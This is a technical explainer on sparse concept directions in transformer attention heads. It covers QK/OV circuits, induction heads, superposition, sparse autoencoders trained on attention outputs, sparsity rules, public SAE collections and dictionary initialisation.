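# Sparse concept directions in transformer attention heads

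## Attention heads, concept directions and superposition

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while the rest of the computation runs separately at each position. Researchers who study sparse concept directions try to identify what information the heads carry. They treat each vector inside an attention layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept, such as the current sentence being a question or the text being about pets.

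It is hard to describe a model neuron by neuron or head by head because these units rarely have a single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron (one coordinate of a layer's activations) that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and a unit with one meaning monosemantic. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated that at least 90% of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used as a test case, have several unrelated roles.

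### What one head computes

Each token position has a vector of length $d$ (768 in GPT-2 Small) called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer then adds its output. Attention layers, each made of several heads, alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at each position independently. Let the column vectors $x_q$ and $x_k$ be the residual streams at position $q$, which receives information, and position $k \le q$, which may supply it.

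A head has four matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, map a residual stream vector down to the head's own smaller dimension $d_{head}$, which is 64 in GPT-2 Small. They give a query vector $W_Q x_q$, a key vector $W_K x_k$ and a value vector $v_k = W_V x_k$. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant that keeps it from growing with the head dimension, is the score for the pair of positions:

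$$s_{qk} = \frac{x_q^T W_Q^T W_K x_k}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

A softmax turns the scores for all available positions into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_{j \le q} e^{s_{qj}}}$$

Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. These weights are the head's attention pattern, and to say that a head attends to position $k$ means that $A_{qk}$ is large. The weighted sum of the value vectors is

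$$z_q = \sum_{k \le q} A_{qk} v_k$$

and the fourth matrix, the output matrix $W_O$, maps it back up to length $d$. The head adds the vector $W_O z_q$ to the residual stream at position $q$.

These are the classical equations, without bias terms or the normalisation step before each layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists variants in newer models, such as grouped-query attention in Llama 3, where several heads share keys and values.

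### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

Substituting the value vectors into the last step gives the head's whole contribution at position $q$ as $\sum_k A_{qk} W_O W_V x_k$. The four matrices therefore affect this contribution only through two products. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of heads on these two products. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ belongs to the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and $W_O W_V$ belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

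They justify the separation with a thought experiment in which the model is run twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second holds those patterns fixed. In the second run, each head's output is a linear function of the residual stream vectors it draws on, so all of a head's nonlinearity is in its attention pattern.

The split also predicts a particular kind of error, which Elhage and colleagues observed in one-layer models. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit directs attention from "in" and "at" back to "keep". The OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", whichever word the attention came from, because its only input is "keep". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

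The heads of a layer run in parallel. In practice, software stacks their $z$ vectors into one long vector, $z_{cat}$, and multiplies it by one large output matrix, and the result equals the sum of the heads' separate contributions:

$$W_O z_{cat} = \sum_h W_O^h z^h$$

The concatenated head output $z_{cat}$ and the attention output $W_O z_{cat}$ are easy to confuse, especially since both have 768 entries in GPT-2 Small. In $z_{cat}$, the first 64 entries come from the first head, the next 64 from the second, and so on. In the attention output, the heads' contributions are added together, so they can't be separated using that vector alone.

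### Induction heads

Heads in different layers can work together. The best-known case is induction, in which the model predicts B after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. For example, if a text has mentioned a "blackboard", which the model receives as "black" and "board", the model is likely to predict "board" after a later "black".

One head cannot do this by itself. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the residual streams at B and at the second A have nothing in common at the start, so no score between them could reflect the earlier pairing. The simplest solution takes two heads in successive layers:

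1. At the position of B, a previous-token head attends one place back, to A, and adds to B's residual stream the information that A came before.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query that matches keys carrying "A came before". The best match is the position of B.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies B, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places.

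Induction appears reliably in larger models, but attention heads do not account for all of it. A head's induction score measures how closely its attention follows the induction pattern. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the top head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, where a random head would score about 0.011. In Pythia-70M, setting the top head's output to zero (a form of ablation) shifted a measure of copying from context by 1.41, while doing the same to the MLP in that layer shifted it by 2.16. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads* showed that the two-layer circuit can form in a model trained without MLPs, but in ordinary models the MLPs evidently contribute as well.

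### Concepts as directions

If a head has several roles, the individual entries of $z$ are a poor way to separate them, because the architecture does not favour those entries over any other direction in the head's 64-dimensional space. Multiplying $W_V$ by any rotation and $W_O$ by its inverse changes the entries of $z$ but leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same.

The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions, wherever these happen to point. An activation vector $h$ is then approximately a weighted sum

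$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that concept on the present input. The concept itself may be a very complicated function of the text; only the step from strengths to activations has to be linear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to an old result on word vectors as motivation: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out close to "queen". They also argue that linear storage suits the architecture, since most of what a network does is multiply by matrices. Attention heads are a good illustration. If $x_k$ contains a concept at strength $\alpha$ along $w$, the head adds $\alpha A_{qk} W_O W_V w$ to position $q$, so the concept arrives as a direction too, with its strength scaled by the attention weight.

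*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have directions, from the strong version, that all of them do. The weak version has good support, partly from steering, where researchers add a direction to a model's activations and its behaviour changes accordingly. The strong version is false for some models. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, discuss a well-known possible exception, in which days of the week and months of the year appear to lie on circles in two-dimensional planes. This case is contested, because several correlated one-dimensional concepts compressed into a layer can also produce a circle.

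### Superposition

A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly tracks many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models store them anyway, along directions that overlap. High-dimensional geometry makes this less costly than it sounds, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. The cost is interference. For directions of length 1, reading off concept $i$ with a dot product gives

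$$w_i^T h = \alpha_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \alpha_j \, w_i^T w_j$$

so every other active concept leaks into the reading in proportion to its overlap with $w_i$.

Three directions in a plane are enough to show the effect. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents red as $(1, 0)$, green as $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue as $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$. Any two of these directions are 120 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.5. The readout takes the dot product of $h$ with each direction and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

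| Active concepts | Vector $h$ | Dot products (red, green, blue) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one colour active, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readout is exact. With two active, the readout gives 0.5 for each when the true strength is 1. A more elaborate decoder could still recover both strengths, because $h$ determines them uniquely as long as at most two colours are active. With three active, $h$ is zero, the same as when no colour is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

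The simple readout therefore depends on sparsity. If each colour is active independently on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any colour have more than one, and the readout is nearly always right. If each colour is active half the time, more than half of the inputs with any colour have two or three, and the readout fails on them.

Real layers have far more dimensions than a plane. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least $\sqrt{(n-d)/(d(n-1))}$. This bound is 0.5 for the triangle, but only about 0.034 for 6,144 directions in 768 dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that when the directions are suitably well spread, a ReLU readout with a bias correctly identifies the active concepts whenever there are at most roughly $\sqrt{d}$ of them. For nearly all random combinations, the limit is higher, on the order of $d/\log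 n$. Their concepts are either on or off, which makes the task easier than recovering strengths.

Small networks can learn superposition in training, storing more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The evidence for large language models is less direct, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because two perpendicular concept directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes also make both neurons respond to both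 concepts, even though the directions do not overlap.

### Sparse, monosemantic directions

Describing attention with a dictionary of concepts also requires that a model's activations break down into directions that each have one meaning, with only a few active at any token. Linearity, superposition, and sparse monosemantic directions are separate hypotheses, and evidence for one does not establish the others. A model with fewer concepts than dimensions could represent all of them linearly without superposition. Superposition, as researchers usually define it, assumes that the concepts in question are represented linearly, but it does not imply that a search for sparse directions will find them.

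A direction can also be sparse without having a single meaning, and vice versa. A direction might be active on only one token in ten thousand and still cover two unrelated things, while a direction for "this text is in English" would have a clear meaning but be active almost all the time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that sparsity is not a good proxy for interpretability.

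Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to show how polysemantic units can arise even where superposition is impossible. Their example has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the second arrangement, in which the neuron has two meanings.

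Some directions seem to fit the hypothesis. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found a direction that is active when "board" should come next by induction, as at the second "black" in the example above. They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active directions. Bricken and colleagues, who used the same method on MLPs, declined to take a side on whether such directions are the model's actual parts or only a convenient description of it.

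Explaining attention this way still requires answering three questions. How can researchers find the directions when nobody has a list of the model's concepts? Which heads carry a given direction, alone or together? Does changing a direction change the model's behaviour, or is the direction only correlated with the behaviour it seems to explain?

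## Learning a sparse dictionary from attention outputs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find candidate concept directions without a list of concepts to look for. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the vector. The SAE is trained without labels to reconstruct vectors accurately from few features. Researchers check only after training whether a feature stands for a concept.

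Two groups developed the method for language models at about the same time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied it to the residual stream in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues applied it to the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer model, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. They chose the SAE over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly because it can handle that much data. They were also concerned that a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot extract, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as simple as an MLP layer. They noted that the same decomposition could apply to the keys, queries and outputs of attention heads, and Kissane and colleagues applied it to the outputs in 2024.

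### The training procedure

Let $x$ be the activation vector to decompose, such as $z_{cat}$ for one layer at one token. It has $d$ entries, and the dictionary has $m$ features, where $m$ is usually several times larger than $d$. For most layers of GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues used 24,576 features, which is 32 times the length of $z_{cat}$. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the language model on ordinary text, without changing its weights, and record $x$ at each token. Vectors from the same document resemble one another, so the training program shuffles together vectors from many documents.
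2. Encode each vector. The encoder matrix and two sets of biases give one number per feature, $a = W_e(x - b_d) + b_e$.
3. Make the result sparse. The original design uses a ReLU, so $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$. The entry $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$.
4. Decode. The reconstruction is $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is column $i$ of the decoder matrix and gives the direction of feature $i$.
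5. Compute the loss, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$.
6. Change the SAE's weights and biases slightly, in whatever way lowers the average loss over a batch of vectors, and go on to the next batch.

The second term of the loss is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total activation. A larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Each direction $d_i$ must have length 1. Otherwise, halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

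### One token in a small dictionary

In an invented example, a layer has two heads, each with a one-dimensional output, so $z_{cat}$ has two entries. The dictionary has three features. The direction $d_1 = (1, 0)$ involves only the first head, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ involves only the second, and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$ involves both. For simplicity, row $i$ of the encoder matrix equals $d_i$, the bias $b_d$ is zero, and $\lambda$ is 0.4.

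At one token, $z_{cat}$ is $(2, 1.5)$. If the encoder biases are zero, the encoder gives 2, 1.5 and −2.4 for the three features. The ReLU sets the third to zero, and the decoder returns $2d_1 + 1.5d_2 = (2, 1.5)$, which equals $z_{cat}$. The loss is $0.4 \times 3.5 = 1.40$, all from the penalty.

The update therefore lowers the biases of the first two features, because slightly smaller activations reduce the penalty more than they increase the reconstruction error. If this were the only token and only these biases could change, they would settle at −0.2. The activations would then be 1.8 and 1.3, and the loss would be $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.4 \times 3.1 = 1.32$. The loss is lower than before, but both activations are now too low. In general, for a single feature of true strength $s$, the activation that minimises $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $s - \lambda/2$. The reduction is the same for strong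 and weak features, except that features weaker than $\lambda/2$ get an activation of zero.

### Sparsity rules without the L1 penalty

Newer SAEs avoid this shrinkage by controlling the number of active features and not their total strength. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries of $a$ at each token and sets the others to zero:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(a)$$

The TopK loss needs only the reconstruction term, although some versions add a term to prevent dead features. BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of $B$ tokens. It keeps the $kB$ largest activations in the batch, so some tokens can have more than $k$ active features and others fewer.

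A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss includes a penalty on the number of active features, $\|f\|_0$. This number changes only in jumps, so its slope with respect to a threshold is zero almost everywhere, and ordinary gradient descent cannot learn the thresholds. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) solved this by using an artificial slope in a narrow band around each threshold. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) changed the penalty to $\lambda \frac{2}{L^*}(\|f\|_0 - L^*)^2$, which pulls the number of active features towards a chosen target $L^*$.

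The small dictionary above shows how the rules differ. Suppose a second token has $z_{cat} = (0.1, 0.3)$. Before any bias is added, the encoder gives 0.1, 0.3 and −0.3.

| Rule | Activations at (2, 1.5) | Activations at (0.1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with biases of −0.2 | 1.8, 1.3, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0 |
| BatchTopK with k = 1, both tokens in one batch | 2, 1.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
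| JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 | 2, 1.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

TopK assigns one feature to each token, although the first token needs two and the second hardly needs any. BatchTopK and JumpReLU both put the two features where they reduce the error most. With BatchTopK, the result for one token depends on which other tokens are in the batch, so researchers normally switch to a fixed threshold after training. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) similarly trained an ordinary TopK SAE with exactly $K$ active features per token, then replaced the rule with a threshold that leaves $K$ active on average.

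The choice of rule affects efficiency more than how interpretable the features are. In tests on the residual stream of three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, He, Shu and colleagues found that TopK cut the number of active features from about 150 to 50 with equal or better reconstruction. GPT-4o rated the meanings of both types' features about equally consistent. Lieberum and colleagues also report that human raters found little difference between features from JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs.

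### Where to attach the dictionary

The training procedure works on any vector in an attention layer. Kissane and colleagues chose $z_{cat}$ because it keeps the heads' outputs separate. Each direction $d_i$ splits into one slice per head, and the norms of the slices indicate which heads the feature depends on. The corresponding direction in the residual stream is $W_O d_i$.

An SAE trained on the attention output $W_O z_{cat}$ finds directions in the residual stream, so researchers can compare them directly with the directions that later layers read. However, these directions can't be split into slices for the separate heads.

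Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features in $z_{cat}$ and in the attention layer's output, since the output is a linear function of $z_{cat}$. But training an SAE on each vector weights errors differently. If a dictionary trained on $z_{cat}$ leaves an error $e$, the resulting error in the layer's output is $W_O e$. Suppose $W_O$ shrinks vectors along some direction to a tenth of their length. An error of length 1 in that direction counts in full when the SAE trains on $z_{cat}$, but changes the residual stream by only 0.1. A dictionary trained on $z_{cat}$ may therefore use some of its features on information that barely affects the layer's output.

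The output matrix does shrink some directions a great deal. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use. They took the singular values of a large set of activation vectors, which measure the spread along each of the main directions, and divided them by their sum to get shares $p_k$. The effective rank is then

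$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

The effective rank equals the full number of dimensions if the spread is equal in all of them, and 1 if the vectors vary along a single line. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 models. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39.1% of the dimensions of the attention output were enough to undo 99% of the damage from deleting it, while the MLP output required 95.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this compression to the output matrix. The compression makes a sparse dictionary harder to train on attention outputs, because many randomly chosen starting directions lie largely outside the space in use and become dead features.

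Value vectors are a third option. A dictionary of value vectors would describe what a head could copy from each position, but not whether it did, because it would leave out the attention weights. A concept with strength 3 at a position with an attention weight of 0.01 adds only 0.03 to $z$. In models with grouped-query attention, the dictionary also could not distinguish heads that share values but attend to different positions. None of the public collections described below includes a dictionary of value vectors.

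### One dictionary per layer

Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE on all the heads of a layer together, so that it could find concepts spread over several heads. In the invented example, the third feature is spread over the two heads. When it is active at strength 2, the first head outputs −1.2 and the second −1.6. The joint dictionary can describe this with one feature, whereas separate dictionaries for the two heads would need two features, with nothing in either dictionary to connect them.

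*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes an SAE that reconstructs each head's output separately, using one set of features shared by all heads in the model. This makes it simple to list which features each head uses on a task, but a concept that exists only in the sum of several heads' outputs has no feature of its own. By default, the SAE is trained on only ten example texts from the task under study.

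The joint approach also has a weakness, because an SAE can activate fewer features by using one dictionary entry for two concepts that often occur together. If one head writes the first concept and another head writes the second, the feature looks like a single concept spread over two heads. A feature with large slices for several heads is therefore worth investigating but does not prove that the heads compute something together.

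### Measuring sparsity and accuracy

L0 is the average number of features active at a token. A low L0 makes each token's description short, but it is worth little if the reconstruction leaves out what the model needs. To test this, researchers run the language model with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and see how much worse it predicts text. Loss recovered compares this damage with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

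$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{SAE} - L_{model}}{L_{zero} - L_{model}}$$

Here $L_{model}$ is the average prediction loss of the unaltered model, $L_{SAE}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{zero}$ is the loss with zeros. If these are 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5, the SAE recovers 80% of the loss. A perfect reconstruction would score 100%.

The score depends heavily on how much zeroing the activations raises the loss. Suppose that setting the residual stream to zero in the same model raises the loss to 10. A residual stream SAE that raises the loss to 3.35 then recovers 95%, although it increases the loss by more than three times as much as the attention SAE does. For this reason, Kissane and colleagues warn against comparing scores between different places in a model and recommend reporting the raw losses as well. They also mention the objection that zero is too harsh a baseline, and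 that replacing an activation with its average might be fairer. They kept zero to make their results comparable with those of Bricken and colleagues.

### Results from the first attention dictionaries

Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on $z_{cat}$ in three models: all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, the second layer of the two-layer model GELU-2L, and one layer of Google's Gemma-2B. They aimed for an L0 of about 20 and a loss recovered of about 80%, close to what Bricken and colleagues had achieved on an MLP. Two of the authors then inspected 30 randomly chosen features from each SAE, leaving out dead ones. They counted a feature as interpretable if they could see a clear pattern in the 20 texts that activated it most and in a sample of weaker activations.

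Layer numbers in the table start at 0. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of interpretable features.

| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 Small, 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
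| GPT-2 Small, 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 Small, 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| GELU-2L, 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
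| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

On average, 80% of the sampled features in GPT-2 Small were interpretable. The samples are too small to rank most of the layers, but layers 8 and 11 seem to have fewer interpretable features than layers 2 and 4, since their intervals do not overlap. The result for Gemma-2B is weaker on all three measures. It comes from a single layer and a somewhat different loss function, so it does not show that attention becomes harder to decompose in larger models. All the percentages depend on the judgement of people who knew what they hoped to find. The authors acknowledge that they may have accepted some features with several meanings and missed others with abstract meanings.

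Three families of features appeared in all three models:

- Induction features are active when a particular token should come next by induction, like the "board" feature described earlier.
- Local context features are active for a short stretch with a clear end. One is active in questions that start with "Which", up to the question mark.
- High-level context features stay active for most of a text, for example one about pets.

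All of these depend on earlier text, as one would expect of attention. The induction family made up about 5% of the live features in GELU-2L. Kissane and colleagues picked out 586 features that came mainly from the model's induction head and checked whether each was active where its token was due by induction. Of the 586, 450 were active in more than 60% of those places, compared with 3 of 500 features that had little to do with that head. If a model has one such feature for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, the 16,384 features of this dictionary cannot cover them all.

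GPT-2 Small also had families of features that were not found in GELU-2L. Some detect repeated tokens, some continue a sequence of numbers or dates, some predict a name from earlier in the text, and some make the model less likely to repeat a word.

### Larger public dictionaries

Later SAE collections cover every layer of much larger models. Lieberum and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues trained their attention SAEs on $z_{cat}$, following Kissane and colleagues. He, Shu and colleagues used the attention output, as did He, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

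| Collection | Source | Models | Attention SAEs use | Features per attention SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | $z_{cat}$ | 16,000 to 131,000 |
| Llama Scope | He, Shu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | attention output | 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | $z_{cat}$ | 16,000 to 256,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | attention output | 16,000 and 65,000 (1.7B) |

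Gemma Scope 2 also includes versions adapted to the chat models by continuing to train the original SAEs on conversations. The Qwen3 collection covers only chat models, and its developers said in June 2026 that they would release the weights in the coming months. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) has no SAEs for attention outputs. Its SAEs for seven Qwen models cover only the residual stream, where the contributions of attention and MLPs are already mixed.

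Results from these collections conflict on how well SAEs work on attention. In both Gemma collections, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the model's loss more than doing the same for attention. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because all information between layers passes through the residual stream, while one attention layer adds only a small part of it. He, Wang and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3, where attention SAEs preserved the model's performance worst. They suggest that attention is more closely tied to interactions between tokens, which would make errors there more harmful. Llama Scope also had its best results on the residual stream.

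The attachment point might explain the disagreement. The two collections that use $z_{cat}$ have better results for attention than for the residual stream, while the two that use the attention output have worse results for attention. The low effective rank of attention outputs would fit this pattern, but the collections also differ in their models and training text, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The sparsity rule probably does not explain the disagreement, because the Qwen3 and Gemma SAEs both use JumpReLU.

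A larger dictionary does not always help. On attention outputs in Qwen3-1.7B, He, Wang and colleagues found that SAEs with 65,000 features preserved performance less consistently across layers than SAEs with 16,000 at the same L0. In layer 2, the larger dictionary reconstructed the activations unusually poorly. The researchers suspect that the extra features split stable concepts into narrower, less consistent pieces.

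Lieberum and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of attention SAEs in Gemma 2 9B rises quickly over the first tokens of a text and is nearly flat after about 100. They suggest that attention does more when there is more earlier text to use. Averaging the error over short texts can therefore make an attention SAE look better than it is on long ones.

There is less evidence on whether attention features in these larger models have clear meanings. The ratings in Llama Scope and the published scores in Gemma Scope 2 cover only residual stream features. The human ratings for Gemma 2 included attention features from three layers, but Lieberum and colleagues report them by type of SAE rather than by place in the model.

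## Initialising the dictionary and preventing dead features

A poor choice of starting weights and biases can leave much of an SAE's dictionary unused. A feature is called dead if it never activates over a large sample of text, often 10 million tokens. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of the features in a large SAE for GPT-2 Small died when they took no precautions.

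Dead features rarely recover on their own. Training adjusts a weight only when a small change to it would affect the loss. If a feature is inactive on every token, small changes to its encoder weights leave it inactive and do not affect the reconstruction, so training does not move those weights. The feature can revive only if something else changes, such as a shared bias or the activations of other features.

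### Starting weights and biases

Usually, each decoder direction $d_i$ starts as a random vector of length 1, and the encoder matrix starts as the transpose of the decoder matrix. Each feature then initially responds to the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction, though the two can diverge during training. Gao and colleagues found that initialising the encoder this way substantially lowered the reconstruction error. This initialisation and an auxiliary loss described below accounted for most of their reduction in dead features. The scale of the initial weights matters less. Wang and colleagues searched for the scale with the lowest initial error, but found that any reasonable scale gave similar results.

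The decoder bias $b_d$ should start near the centre of the data. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show why. Let $\mu$ be the average activation vector. If both biases start at zero, the encoder's value for feature $i$ is

$$a_i = d_i^T \mu + d_i^T (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the text. Suppose one entry of $x$ is always about 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. If a feature has a weight of 0.01 on that entry, the entry always adds about 10 to the feature's input, so the feature is active on every token. With a weight of −0.01, the feature is never active.

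Simon and colleagues measure the problem with the ratio $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each entry. For a sample of 100,000 tokens, they derive that the share of features whose value never rises above zero is about

$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 0.001% for $\gamma = 1$ and 34% for $\gamma = 10$, and it approaches 50% for very large $\gamma$. TopK can leave even more features dead, because a feature with a positive value may still never rank among the $k$ largest. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of features that were dead under TopK before training.

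Setting $b_d$ to the centre of the data removes the constant term. Researchers often use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the sampled vectors, because a few extremely long vectors can pull the mean far from a typical token's vector. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of features were dead at the start without centring, 89% with the mean and none with the geometric median. In most models, the mean and the geometric median are nearly the same.

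The encoder bias $b_e$ controls how often each feature is active when training begins. In *Circuits Updates*, an informal Anthropic bulletin, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) set it separately for each feature so that about 10,000 features are initially active per token. In a dictionary of one million features, each is then active on about 1% of tokens. The researchers think this is important for avoiding dead features, but they did not test each part of their recipe separately.

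### Starting from data samples

Each feature can start from an actual activation vector instead of a random direction, which is chosen without regard to the model's activations. An activation vector already contains some of the concepts the SAE is supposed to find.

Peigné, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*, compared dictionaries initialised with data samples and with random perpendicular directions. The tests used artificial data that compressed 256, 512 or 1,024 known features into 128 dimensions. Each dictionary's score was the average cosine similarity between each true feature and the most similar direction in the dictionary. Dictionaries initialised with data samples scored above 0.60 immediately and those initialised with random directions scored below 0.30, but the random ones always reached 0.99 sooner.

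Peigné's explanation is that rare features are missing from the sample or hidden behind common ones. Suppose a researcher initialises 24,576 features from randomly chosen tokens. A concept active on 1% of tokens will be present in about 246 of the starting vectors, but a concept active on one token in a million has a 2.4% chance of being present in any. Even if the sample includes the rare concept, its vector also contains other concepts. If a vector contains 20 equally strong, perpendicular concepts, its cosine similarity with each is $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22.

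Peigné therefore tried starting some features from unusual vectors, or from what remained of a vector after subtracting its cluster's centre. The best version was about 10% faster than the random start, but the results varied oddly with the settings, and Peigné warned against relying on them.

Two years of larger SAEs later, data samples look more useful. Bhargava, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in a later issue of *Circuits Updates*, pick one random activation vector $x$ per feature, subtract the mean and blend the result with a random vector $r$:

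$$w = s(x - \mu) + (1 - s)r$$

The vectors $w$ become the rows of the encoder, and the decoder is the transpose of the encoder. With $s = 0.8$, an SAE with 524,000 features for a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 had about 17% fewer active features per token and about 4% less reconstruction error. These preliminary results do not show whether the method finds more rare concepts. Bhargava and colleagues also cite work on vision models that keeps directions within the range of the data throughout training.

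The starting point may matter so much because training moves the directions less than one might expect. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. On the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs captured only about 6% less of the variation in the activations than unrestricted ones. A large dictionary can evidently reconstruct activations well by slightly adjusting random directions.

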